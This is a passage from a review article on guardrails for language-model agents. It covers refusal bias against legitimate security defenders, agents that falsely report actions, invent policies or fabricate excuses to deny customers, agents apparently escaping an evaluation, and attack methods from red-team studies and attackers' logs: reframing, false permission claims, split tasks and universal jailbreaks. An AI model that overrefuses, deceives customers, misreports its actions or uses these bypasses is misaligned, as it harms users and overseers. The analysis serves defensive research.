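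With only 14 plans, the 71% is a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 88% if the plans were a random sample, but the researchers chose the scenarios. The agents were also simulated by language models and not part of a live business system. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) offers a larger test set of 253 harmful tasks for agents, each split into three to nine parts. To check that each part looked harmless on its own, the developers gave it to three guard models without the rest of the task.

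In the smaller study, however, another language model that scored single parts against the company's policy could partly detect the violations that the classifiers missed. In 12 of the 14 cases, it gave at least one part a 4 out of 5, which was high enough to count as a likely violation. This seems hard to reconcile with the paper's proof that no better classifier of single parts can close the gap.

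### What honest professionals already lose

A defence against reframing has to let through legitimate requests that sound like attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them. That figure includes vague or evasive answers, which the researchers identified by searching for typical phrases. The refusal rate reached 43.8% for requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% for requests to analyse malware.

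The models refused requests more often when students said they had permission (21.8%) than when they didn't (11.6%). Among requests containing security terms associated with attacks, the rates were 50.0% and 28.7%. Removing the statements from refused requests lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, because a model can answer the same request differently on a second try.

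The models may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks. In Buskila's experiment, a claimed purpose instead made the medical model more compliant. The two studies cover different models and subjects, but together they suggest that such claims are a poor basis for deciding whether to comply, because they can help an attacker with one model and hurt an honest user with another.

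Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. Security terms and statements of permission alone gave predictions only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.572 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A numerical representation of the whole request's meaning gave 0.827. The models evidently refused requests that were close in meaning to harmful ones, as defenders' requests usually are. This study too concerned trained refusals, but a guardrail trained on similar examples could easily have the same problem.

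### Judging the reply

A reply can reveal the real purpose of a disguised request, and WildGuard raised fewer false alarms when it examined replies. But a false purpose can carry over into the reply. For example, a reply addressed to investigators may contain the same harmful details as one addressed to criminals.

*GuardrailAgent* tests AutoDefense, a system in which several agents jointly judge the reply, on jailbreak prompts that had all drawn harmful replies from a model. AutoDefense caught 47.3% of them. The output checks in OpenAI's moderation system and Llama Guard 4 caught much smaller shares, 3.1% and 13.7%, of the attacks that their own input checks had missed. Those attacks were probably harder on average, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

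Llama Guard 4 raised false alarms on 0.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts, and OpenAI's system on 2.2%. These rates suggest that requests like help with an email to a professor, one of the test prompts, will rarely be flagged. They are little evidence of how often a toxicologist's legitimate requests would be flagged. A toxicologist may need exactly the information that an output check is supposed to stop, and reading the reply more accurately would only make the check more likely to detect it.

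### Inferring the intent

Farzam and colleagues try to separate a request's goal from its framing inside the protected model. They had GPT-4.1 write prompts that keep one goal and vary the framing, and others that keep the framing and vary the goal, for a total of 6,269 prompts. A small network then learns to convert the model's activations into two lists of numbers, $v_g$ for the goal and $v_f$ for the framing. Its training minimises

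$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} + \lambda_{\text{orth}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} + \lambda_{\text{recon}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}.$$

The contrast term brings prompts with the same goal closer together in $v_g$ and prompts with the same framing closer together in $v_f$. The second term discourages overlap between $v_g$ and $v_f$, and the third penalises the loss of information about the original activations. The constants $\lambda_{\text{orth}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{recon}}$ weight those two terms.

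Their guardrail, FrameShield, uses only the framing. It learns what is normal from about 1,200 harmless prompts. For a new prompt $x$, it centres and rescales $v_f$ to get $z_f(x)$, removes the part that lies along the main directions in which harmless framings vary, and measures what remains:

$$s(x) = \lVert z_f(x) - PP^\top z_f(x) \rVert^2.$$

Here $P$ contains the main directions, and a high score means an unusual framing. On eight small open models, the version of FrameShield that selects the most informative layer was correct about 74% to 94% of the time, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield. The separation of framing from goal is far from complete. In Llama-3-8B, the framing accounted for 22% of the variation in $v_f$, the list that should describe the framing, and the goal accounted for 18%.

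FrameShield doesn't need to recognise a request's goal, so it can detect a familiar framing used to disguise a new goal. For the same reason, it may flag a novelist's harmless request if the framing is unusual. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the normal scores, so about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts should exceed it. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, then out of 100,000 prompts FrameShield would flag about 5,000 harmless ones, and even if it caught all 100 attacks, around 98% of its flags would be false alarms. That might be acceptable if a flag only triggers a closer check, but it would be hard to accept if flagged prompts are refused.

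Other guardrails infer the intent from the text itself. *DT-Guard* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters on examples labelled with the user's intent. The training includes written reasoning, but the finished guardrail gives its verdict without any, which saves time. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, is 0.878. Because the score merges both kinds of error, a hospital can't use it to work out how many of its staff's questions the guardrail would block. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a request to bring out a hidden intent and then has several models score it. Its tests pair 300 harmful requests with 300 harmless ones that sound sensitive, so they at least measure both kinds of error.

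*Safety Context Injection* (2026) proposes a milder response to doubtful requests. The guardrail refuses a request $x$ only if it is clearly unsafe. Otherwise it puts a risk assessment $\mathcal{R}$ before the request, and the protected model $M_p$ returns $M_p(\mathcal{R} \oplus x)$. An honest professional can still get an answer, while the model has a warning about what the request might really be for. But the warning could also make the model too cautious, since extra context about a legitimate purpose coincided with more refusals in the competition.

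None of these methods can distinguish between two people who write the same request in the same context for different reasons. More context may help if the guardrail can get it.

### Reading the whole plan or conversation

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that guardrails usually assume harm appears in individual prompts or responses, an assumption that often fails for agents. The obvious remedy is to check the whole sequence. Anthropic's exchange classifier already does this for conversations, and a plan can be checked the same way before any agent starts work.

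Ahad and colleagues had a small Llama model score complete plans against the company's policy. It flagged all 14 attack plans, but also five of 14 variants that the researchers had changed to comply with the policy, a false positive rate of 36%. A second model had to quote the policy clause that a plan violated. This requirement removed all five false alarms, and the model also cleared another eight honest plans, but it was uncertain about four of the attack plans.

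The paper reports that the second model and the rules that track data together detected all ten confirmed attacks. That result is partly circular, because a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the second model had labeled it unsafe, so any violation the model missed was left out of the count. The absence of false positives is more informative, but it rests on only eight honest plans, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 31% at 95% confidence.

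Long conversations make both kinds of error harder to avoid. A pharmacist who asks about dozens of drugs in a day may build up a history that looks more suspicious than any single question. An attacker can spread the parts of a harmful request over time and over several tools or agents, or put unrelated requests between them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) counts a flag as correct only if it comes within a certain window of the conversation, so a monitor gets no credit for flagging a conversation from the start. That rule matters because flagging early is easy for a monitor but harms honest users.

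### Tracking where the data came from

A guardrail can also ignore a request's stated purpose and track what the plan does with data. Ahad and colleagues wrote four fixed rules to flag plans that send data outside the company, retrieve more than the task needs, deploy something without human approval, or combine harmless fields that together identify a person. The rules flagged nine of the ten confirmed attacks and none of the eight honest plans. In the case of the board's account figures, the request's reasonable wording made no difference, because the rules connected the bulk retrieval in the first part with the outside service in the last.

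The rules found these patterns by keyword, so they can miss a route described in other words. They would probably also produce more false positives in a real company than they did on eight plans. A legitimate transfer to an outside auditor looks much like a leak unless the guardrail has a record of the approval. Strict tracking can reduce usefulness in other ways, as it did with FIDES.

Ahad and colleagues argue that systems like FIDES act too late for split goals because they check each part as it runs. They didn't test this, and the argument isn't entirely convincing. A rule at the last step could still stop the publication if the records keep the label "customer data" through all three steps. In a plain chat, tracking offers much less protection because the harmful information may come from the model's training and go straight to the user.

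### Checking permission outside the model

Campbell and colleagues point out that permission in real security work is explicit, tied to a role and auditable. An application could check records of that permission instead of relying on what the user writes. For example, before an agent tests a network, ordinary code could check that a signed contract covers it. A more convincing story wouldn't help an attacker pass this check, because the result doesn't depend on the story.

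This is a proposal, not a measured result, because the competition data contain only written claims of permission. Companies already use a coarse version that checks who the customer is but not what each request is for. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to a small number of organisations because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI planned similar limits for comparable technology.

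The check would wrongly block honest people who lack the right records, such as a freelance researcher, a student or an employee whose new role isn't in the system yet. They could no longer get help by explaining themselves, because the check is designed to prevent that. A company could reduce this problem by letting staff approve exceptions quickly.

The records also have to be specific. The attacker in the study of split goals is a legitimate employee with ordinary access, so a check on identity alone would let the request through. To decide whether the board's figures can be sent, the guardrail would need a record of whether sending those figures to that outside service was approved.

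## Red-team studies and records of real attacks

In a red-team study, people attack a system with its owner's permission and change their approach when an attempt fails. Das and colleagues tested CommandSans, the small model that strips tool results of instructions meant for an AI, on fixed benchmarks and then against a red team.

### CommandSans on benchmarks and against experts

The main benchmark, AgentDojo, gives an agent 97 tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and plants injections in the tool results. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, 34.67% of the attacks succeeded without a guardrail. The original CommandSans lowered the rate to 5.80%, and a version also trained on artificial attacks lowered it to 3.48%.

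A conventional injection detector did even better by this measure, at 0%, but its false alarms left the agent almost useless even without attacks. With the retrained CommandSans, the agent completed 77% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 69% without a guardrail. The increase amounts to eight tasks, so it may be mostly chance. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed four and five fewer tasks, respectively, than without the guardrail.

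Das and colleagues also trained a model that deletes text in the same way but looks only for malicious injections. With that model, 21.92% of the attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded. Looking for any instruction to an AI therefore seems to work much better than looking only for malicious ones.

The other benchmarks give a less tidy picture. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | No guardrail | Conventional detector | CommandSans, original | CommandSans, retrained |
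|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 34.7 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| InjecAgent | 46.4 | 0.9 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| SEP | 68.3 | 67.5 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| BIPIA | 57.1 | 40.7 | 13.8 | 26.5 |

The detector is nearly perfect on InjecAgent, where the attacks open with stock phrases, and useless on SEP, where ordinary questions and instructions are embedded in a longer text. Retraining helped CommandSans on three benchmarks but nearly doubled the attack success rate on BIPIA. The rate rose most on questions about data tables, from 11% to 45%. Neither the original nor the retrained version helped much on BIPIA's programming tasks, because CommandSans deleted the attacker's instruction but left the attacker's code in place.

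For the red-team study, Das and colleagues built a simple email agent that could read, search and send messages. In each attempt, the attacker placed one email in the agent's inbox, and the system then sent the agent a fixed request to summarise certain messages. The attack succeeded if the agent forwarded the summaries to an outsider or sent a message of the attacker's choosing. The attackers had more help than most real attackers would get. They knew the agent's design and had its source code, though not the guardrail's trained weights, and the interface showed them which words CommandSans had deleted, so they could revise the email and try again.

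The attacks succeeded 34.37% of the time without a guardrail and 2.82% of the time with the original CommandSans, matching 122 and 10 successes in 355 emails. All ten successes came from two strategies. One disguised words so that the classifier no longer flagged them as part of an instruction. The other presented the attacker's orders as a third party's compliance rules. This semantic reframing worked once in 360 submissions, or about 0.3% of the time, though the paper reports 1%.

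After the study, the researchers retrained the guardrail, and the success rate fell to 1.69%, which corresponds to six emails. They report that the new version stops every disguise that had worked before. If so, the original version must have stopped most of those six emails, so the retrained version seems to miss some attacks that the original caught. Retraining did not fix the reframing, which Das and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of any guardrail that looks for instructions. The attackers also had no chance to work on the retrained version, so the 1.69% is closer to a benchmark result than to a red-team result.

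A rate per attempt also understates what a determined attacker can do. The 0.3% measures how hard the reframing was to find. Someone who has found it can send the same email to every agent behind the same guardrail, and it will probably work on many of them until the developer notices.

### Bounties for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic designed its tests of Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains from a written list of forbidden and permitted content, around that problem. The company paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need one to make a weapon, because the work has many steps and they can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

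In the first programme, 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the model answered under the jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants had a description of the system, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

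None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained more than six such answers. No report contained more than five answers with the full detail of an unguarded model, and the best participant got six across all their reports.

A small calculation shows why partial success may not be enough. If a process has $N$ steps and an attacker has an independent probability $p$ of getting a detailed answer for each, the probability of getting all of them is

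$$P = p^N .$$

With ten steps and the best participant's rate, $p = 0.6$, this is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a more elaborate version that also counts partial answers, and they call it illustrative. Independence is doubtful because the questions differed widely in difficulty. More than 30 reports met the half-detail standard on the easiest question, and only four met it on the hardest. An attacker can also look up a missing step elsewhere.

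Many of the partial successes were probably less useful than their scores suggest. The most successful participants mainly exploited the grading. Some reframed a harmful question as a harmless-sounding scientific one. This changed what they were asking for as well as how the request looked, so the answer may no longer have served the original goal. Others got the model to write at such length that the reply earned points for general technical content.

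Sharma and colleagues also used a random sample of the participants' prompts to separate the guardrail's effect from that of the model's own training. In this sample, the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model without refusal training and about 14% against the ordinary model. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it further to 0.5%.

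These attackers faced the prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Refusing that many messages makes a chatbot much easier to defend but impractical to use. The improved version refused far fewer legitimate requests, but it was not tested against these attackers. The evidence for that version comes from a fixed set of automated attacks about chemical weapons, on which it reduced the success rate from 86% to under 5%.

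Cunningham and colleagues later ran bounties on four designs that refused very little traffic, so the results are more relevant to a real product. Participants now had eight questions, and the maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

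| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The older design had failed completely four times, after what participants reported as an average of 27 hours of work. The exchange classifier failed completely once, after 100 hours. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system exposed one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

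One vulnerability is too few to rank the systems with much confidence, however. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would lead to about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If they occur independently, the probability of finding no more than one is

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12 .$$

So even if the final system were no more robust than the first, a result this good would occur about one time in eight. The evidence for a difference among the last three systems is weaker still. But Anthropic made the later campaigns easier for attackers by giving them sample questions with the grading criteria, and it shifted the rewards towards universal attacks, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

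The third system in the table shows that a clean bounty record does not rule out a universal jailbreak. No bounty participant found one, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no result from such experts for the final system. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) argue in *STACK* that time-limited human red teaming can badly overestimate security. Their attack, which defeats layered classifiers in stages, succeeded 71% of the time against an open-source pipeline.

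Even a successful bypass can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the reply. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49.0% with the other. Both scores are too low for a would-be weapon maker who can't check the answers. But the gap between them suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

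### How long a bypass takes an expert

If every system eventually fails, the time needed to break one is a more useful measure than whether anyone succeeded. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the later model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak.

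*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, gives more precise times. The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, a 42-fold increase. But getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took about 10 minutes. Companies have evidently put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects. A refund shop therefore shouldn't assume that a model that resists questions about pathogens will also resist an argument about a broken lamp.

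More capable models are not automatically better protected. Capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone running a model on their own computer can also leave out external guardrails.

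Results from 2026 suggest that a few hours of expert work is still often enough to jailbreak a model, at least for hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test.

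The next model, GPT-5.6, seems to have been vulnerable too. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with a model) says AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing before launch. Some took only hours to develop, and they apparently left the model's hacking skills intact, unlike the attacks that damaged Claude's science answers. OpenAI reproduced and blocked these attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

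These times aren't comparable with the hours in Anthropic's bounties. Anthropic added up the effort of many people, most of whom failed, while AISI measured how long one specialised team needed to succeed. AISI also attacked complete products, so its times reflect both the guardrails and the model's training. Needing a day of specialist work would stop most casual misuse, but it would hardly stop a criminal group that expects to use the result for weeks. Anyone who gets a working jailbreak from someone else needs no expertise.

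Automation could reduce the effort further. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI has also built an automated attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attacker found more successful prompt injections than human red-teamers and helped train GPT-5.6 to resist them. Attacks spread over a conversation also still work. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Cisco found no model that was completely safe from them.

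### What attackers' own logs contain

Real attackers may not need to be as inventive as red teams. *Keep going bro you've got this*, an August 2026 report by Cisco's threat-intelligence group Talos, analyses prompt logs and project files from people who used AI tools to write malware, run large campaigns and look for software vulnerabilities. The attackers had exposed these files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The files came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

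Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to own the equipment or have permission to test it, and in many cases the model complied without requiring proof. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Other attackers described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Some split a risky job across sessions and files, or wrote a general approval into the notes that the agent reads at the start of each session. One group built a platform called Hephaestus that described every step in neutral words, so the agents carried out harmless-looking tasks without the context that would have revealed their purpose.

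These are the reframings and split goals that researchers have studied in experiments, in simpler form. The report's cases also show where a guardrail might have helped.

One person said he was testing his home network's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic. The model wrote the software. Later messages suggested that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and the model began to object. It kept objecting while he insisted that the devices were his own virtual machines, but he already had the basic tool, so refusing could only make it harder for him to improve it. An earlier check would have had less evidence to go on, and an honest network owner might have made the same original request.

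In another case, the model warned a bulk-mail operator with tens of millions of addresses that his messages implied a relationship with people who had never signed up. He replied that they were former members of his site. The model accepted this, withdrew its ethical objection and made up a reason why the data sets carried other companies' names. Elsewhere in the project, the operator had described those data sets as other companies' audiences. A guardrail could have compared his claim with the project's own files, without having to guess his intentions, much as a refund guardrail can compare a customer's story with the order record.

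A third operator built a system that exploited React2Shell, a publicly known flaw in web software. According to Axios, he scanned 9,180 machines and collected passwords or source code from 54. He had approved 121 kinds of command in advance in his agent's settings, so it rarely had to ask for permission. Requiring him to confirm each command wouldn't have protected his victims, because he was the attacker.

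Other companies have described similar pretexts. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* summarises a report from Google's threat-intelligence group in which attackers posed as students in a security competition. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The operators told the model that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked routine. They broke into a few of the targets.

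### What the logs can't show

Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection, which seems fair for the attackers in its collection. But nobody can calculate an attack success rate from these logs. They come from people careless enough to expose their own files, who may also have approached the models carelessly. Someone who gave up after a first refusal would leave little for a researcher to find. The logs also wouldn't record how many other people the AI company had already blocked or banned.

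Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 has the opposite bias. The company can examine traffic from all its users, but it can report only the campaigns it notices, so a group whose pretext was good enough to avoid suspicion would be missing.

The logs also don't reliably show which safeguard failed. Talos uses the word "guardrail" for anything that makes a model refuse, including its training. When a model accepts a false claim of ownership, a separate classifier may have allowed the request, or there may have been no classifier. A developer deciding whether to retrain the model or add another check would need the provider's records.

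Even a complete count of successful attacks would leave out the honest users who made the same claims as the attackers. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but acknowledged that models have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. A company can't estimate how much legitimate work a stricter guardrail would block without knowing how many of those people use the same words as attackers.

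Refusals have also hindered defenders during a real attack. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attackers were AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI evaluation with deliberately relaxed safeguards. Hugging Face's staff asked their main cloud-based model to analyse the forensic data, but it refused, which delayed the response.

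## Promises and claims that guardrails let through

A false promise or report can get past both a content filter and a tool-call check, because it contains no harmful text and needs no forbidden action.

### Four kinds of false commitment

False commitments differ in what a guardrail would have to know to catch them.

| Kind | Example from the refund shop | What a check would need |
|---|---|---|
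| A promise the agent has no means to keep | It promises to check on a parcel tomorrow, but it runs only when a customer writes | A list of the agent's tools and of when it runs |
| A report of an action it hasn't taken | It reports a $60 payment that it never requested | The record of tool calls |
| A concession against policy | It promises a refund on day 45 | The shop's rules and the order record |
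| An invented reason for not helping | It blames a payment system that is working normally | The state of the system and the shop's rules |

False reports and promises the agent has no means to keep mostly arise in ordinary use, when a customer asks for something reasonable and the agent agrees too readily. Attackers can win concessions by reframing a request, but an agent can also misstate a policy to an honest customer. Agents tend to invent reasons when they can't deliver something or have a motive to withhold it.

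*Agent Meltdowns* (2026), which sorts agents' failures into categories, distinguishes false claims from honest statements of uncertainty. Under its definition, an agent that misreports an email as delivered has made a false claim, but one that admits it couldn't verify the delivery has not, unless it still states a definite conclusion.

### A chatbot's mistake before a tribunal

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline lost money because its chatbot misstated a policy, though no one had attacked the chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and the chatbot told him he could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards, but Air Canada's policy required passengers to apply before the flight. An employee rejected his application, and he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

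According to the law firm WeirFoulds, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy through a link in the chatbot's reply. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a narrower ground than GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises* suggests when it describes the airline as having to honour its chatbot's promises. According to Out-Law News, he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the information was untrue or misleading, that the airline gave it negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. A customer who had tricked the chatbot into giving the same answer would probably have had trouble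 proving reasonable reliance.

Business Law Today notes that this wasn't a court decision, so its weight as a precedent is limited. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) calls it an incremental development, since earlier law dealt with companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. Still, a company whose agent misstates its published refund rules may face legal liability as well as damage to its reputation. To catch the chatbot's answer, a guardrail would have had to compare it with the airline's policy, which the chatbot had linked to.

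### How often agents promise what they can't do

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study promises about what will happen after the agent's current reply. They write a commitment as

$$c = \langle x, y, \varphi, \alpha, \rho, \delta \rangle,$$

where $x$ owes $y$ the action $\alpha$ once the condition $\varphi$ holds, within the time window $\delta$, unless $\rho$ releases $x$ from it. If the refund agent promises to check on a parcel tomorrow, $x$ is the agent, $y$ is the customer and $\alpha$ is the check. The commitment is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry out $\alpha$ at the right time. A developer can work this out from the agent's configuration as soon as the agent makes the promise, without waiting until tomorrow.

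An agent may promise to send an email when it has no tool for sending one, or promise to do something later but not be running when the time comes. It may also promise that a colleague will call back when it has no way to ask a colleague to do so.

The researchers gave 293 follow-up requests, such as reminders and callbacks, to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They varied the tools and counted a response as a failure if it made an empty promise, reported an action that hadn't happened, or promised something feasible without making the necessary tool call.

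| Tools available | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass cases to human staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2% of the responses contained an empty promise and another 8.7% reported an action that hadn't happened. A scheduler nearly eliminated promises that failed because of their timing, but the agents still promised to send emails and remember preferences. Agents also didn't always use the tools they had. With the memory tool, 10.4% of responses reported something as saved or done when no tool call had done it.

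Giving the models the role of a customer-service agent lowered the failure rate without tools from 45.9% to 30.6%. But 27.3% of the customer-service agent's promises were undeliverable ones made on behalf of colleagues, compared with 1.3% for a general assistant. A shop whose agent can't contact the staff should probably check for such promises first.

Every request in the test invites an empty promise, so the rates don't estimate how often customers receive one. The researchers also wrote about half of the requests from templates, and these led to failures in 51.7% of responses without tools. The rate was 26.2% for requests adapted from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% for those from a customer-support collection. Tang and colleagues estimate that chatbot logs from 2023 and 2024 contain only about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies, because few users asked for anything to happen later.

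The automated checker that counted the failures flagged some replies that human annotators considered fine. Even without these false alarms, the failure rate without tools would be at least 31.5%.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a more capable model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of its responses when it had no tools, and never falsely reported an action in 5,860 responses across all the set-ups. It also judged the responses, including its own, so its results may be too favourable. But a difference this large suggests that companies running small models have much more to fix.

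### Invented reasons for saying no

An agent may also invent a reason for failing to help, and its own rules can make this more likely. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* had GPT-4o act as a bank agent and blocked the step a customer needed, such as viewing a bill. A second model played the customer, who grew increasingly frustrated. The researchers then added instructions and restrictions in stages, removing honest ways out such as leaving the role or admitting an earlier mistake.

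While the agent had alternatives to fabricating, the researchers counted no fabrications in 420 turns, although their text describes it citing non-existent audit restrictions near the end of those turns. It also leaked data 62 times in the first 360 turns. Under stricter conditions, it fabricated in six of eight 60-turn sessions. In one case, it blamed a delayed hand-off between two software modules, although its instructions mentioned neither a billing module nor a hand-off.

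The paper calls this behaviour spontaneous, which seems too strong. Earlier stages had allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations and hinted at suitable excuses, and the strictest stage included examples. The experiment does show that well-meant rules can combine badly. If a shop forbids its agent from discussing refund rules, admitting that it can't help or referring a customer elsewhere, the agent may have no honest answer to give on day 45.

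The researchers also tried to correct the agent by adding the real account figures to its context. The agent used the figures if they were added before it had fabricated anything, but ignored them if it had already been inventing excuses for several turns. This is weak evidence because each condition had only one trial, but it suggests that a guardrail should check the first excuse instead of waiting for a pattern.

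A motive to withhold something can have a similar effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models on customer-service cases in which the customer was entitled to something the company would prefer to deny. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question about the case and excluded the case if the model got the entitlement wrong, so a later denial was unlikely to come from ignorance. This check doesn't rule out ignorance for every other false claim, such as an invented fee or deadline.

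Next, the models received a private business objective that favoured the company but didn't tell them to lie. On average, they made false claims in about a quarter of cases. GPT-5.5 made none in the scored cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in just over half. When the instructions told the models to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation, the average rate was about 69%.

Outside debt collection, 82% to 96% of the lies involved a made-up policy, depending on the type of business. These figures include lies the researchers had asked for. A simulated customer could look up the real policy, but how often it did depended on how much it trusted the agent. For the 11 models that lied most often when given only the business objective, the customer noticed 72% of the lies when its initial trust was low and 32% when it was high.

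A tool-call check doesn't help here because refusing a refund doesn't require a forbidden call. The shop may not notice the problem either, since it keeps the money.

### LeanGuard and the limits of checking actions

LeanGuard is a useful test of how much a tool-call check can achieve, because its decision procedure comes with a mathematical proof. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote its policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. With LeanGuard around the refund agent, a payment would go through these steps:

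1. The agent requests a refund, and the surrounding software intercepts the call.
2. A program called an adapter takes the relevant facts from the shop's database, such as who owns the order and whether the shop has delivered it.
3. LeanGuard checks the call against its rules, using these facts and a log of earlier events.
4. If the rules allow the call, LeanGuard records it before the payment runs, so the agent can't repeat it while the outcome is unknown. If they don't, LeanGuard denies the call and can return the broken rule and a hint.

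The call, the facts and the log together form a context $c_t$. For a policy $P$ with permits $\mathcal{P}$, requirements $\mathcal{R}$ and prohibitions $\mathcal{F}$, the decision is

$$D_P(c_t) = \text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(c_t) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{r \in \mathcal{R}} r(c_t) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \neg f(c_t) \;\wedge\; \text{ErrorFree}_P(c_t).$$

A tool call is allowed only if at least one permit covers it, it meets every requirement, and no prohibition applies. Missing or malformed data leads to a denial. Rules can also depend on earlier events. For example, a shop could require that the agent has already looked up the order and that the customer has confirmed the exact refund. A note in a tool result claiming that the customer confirmed it doesn't count as evidence.

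LeanGuard is proven to allow a call only if the call satisfies the formal policy, but that policy may not match what the shop wanted. A language model drafted the policies for one of the two benchmarks, and people corrected them by hand. The guarantee also assumes that the adapter reports the database correctly and that every consequential action passes through LeanGuard, which is hard to ensure for agents that run commands on a computer.

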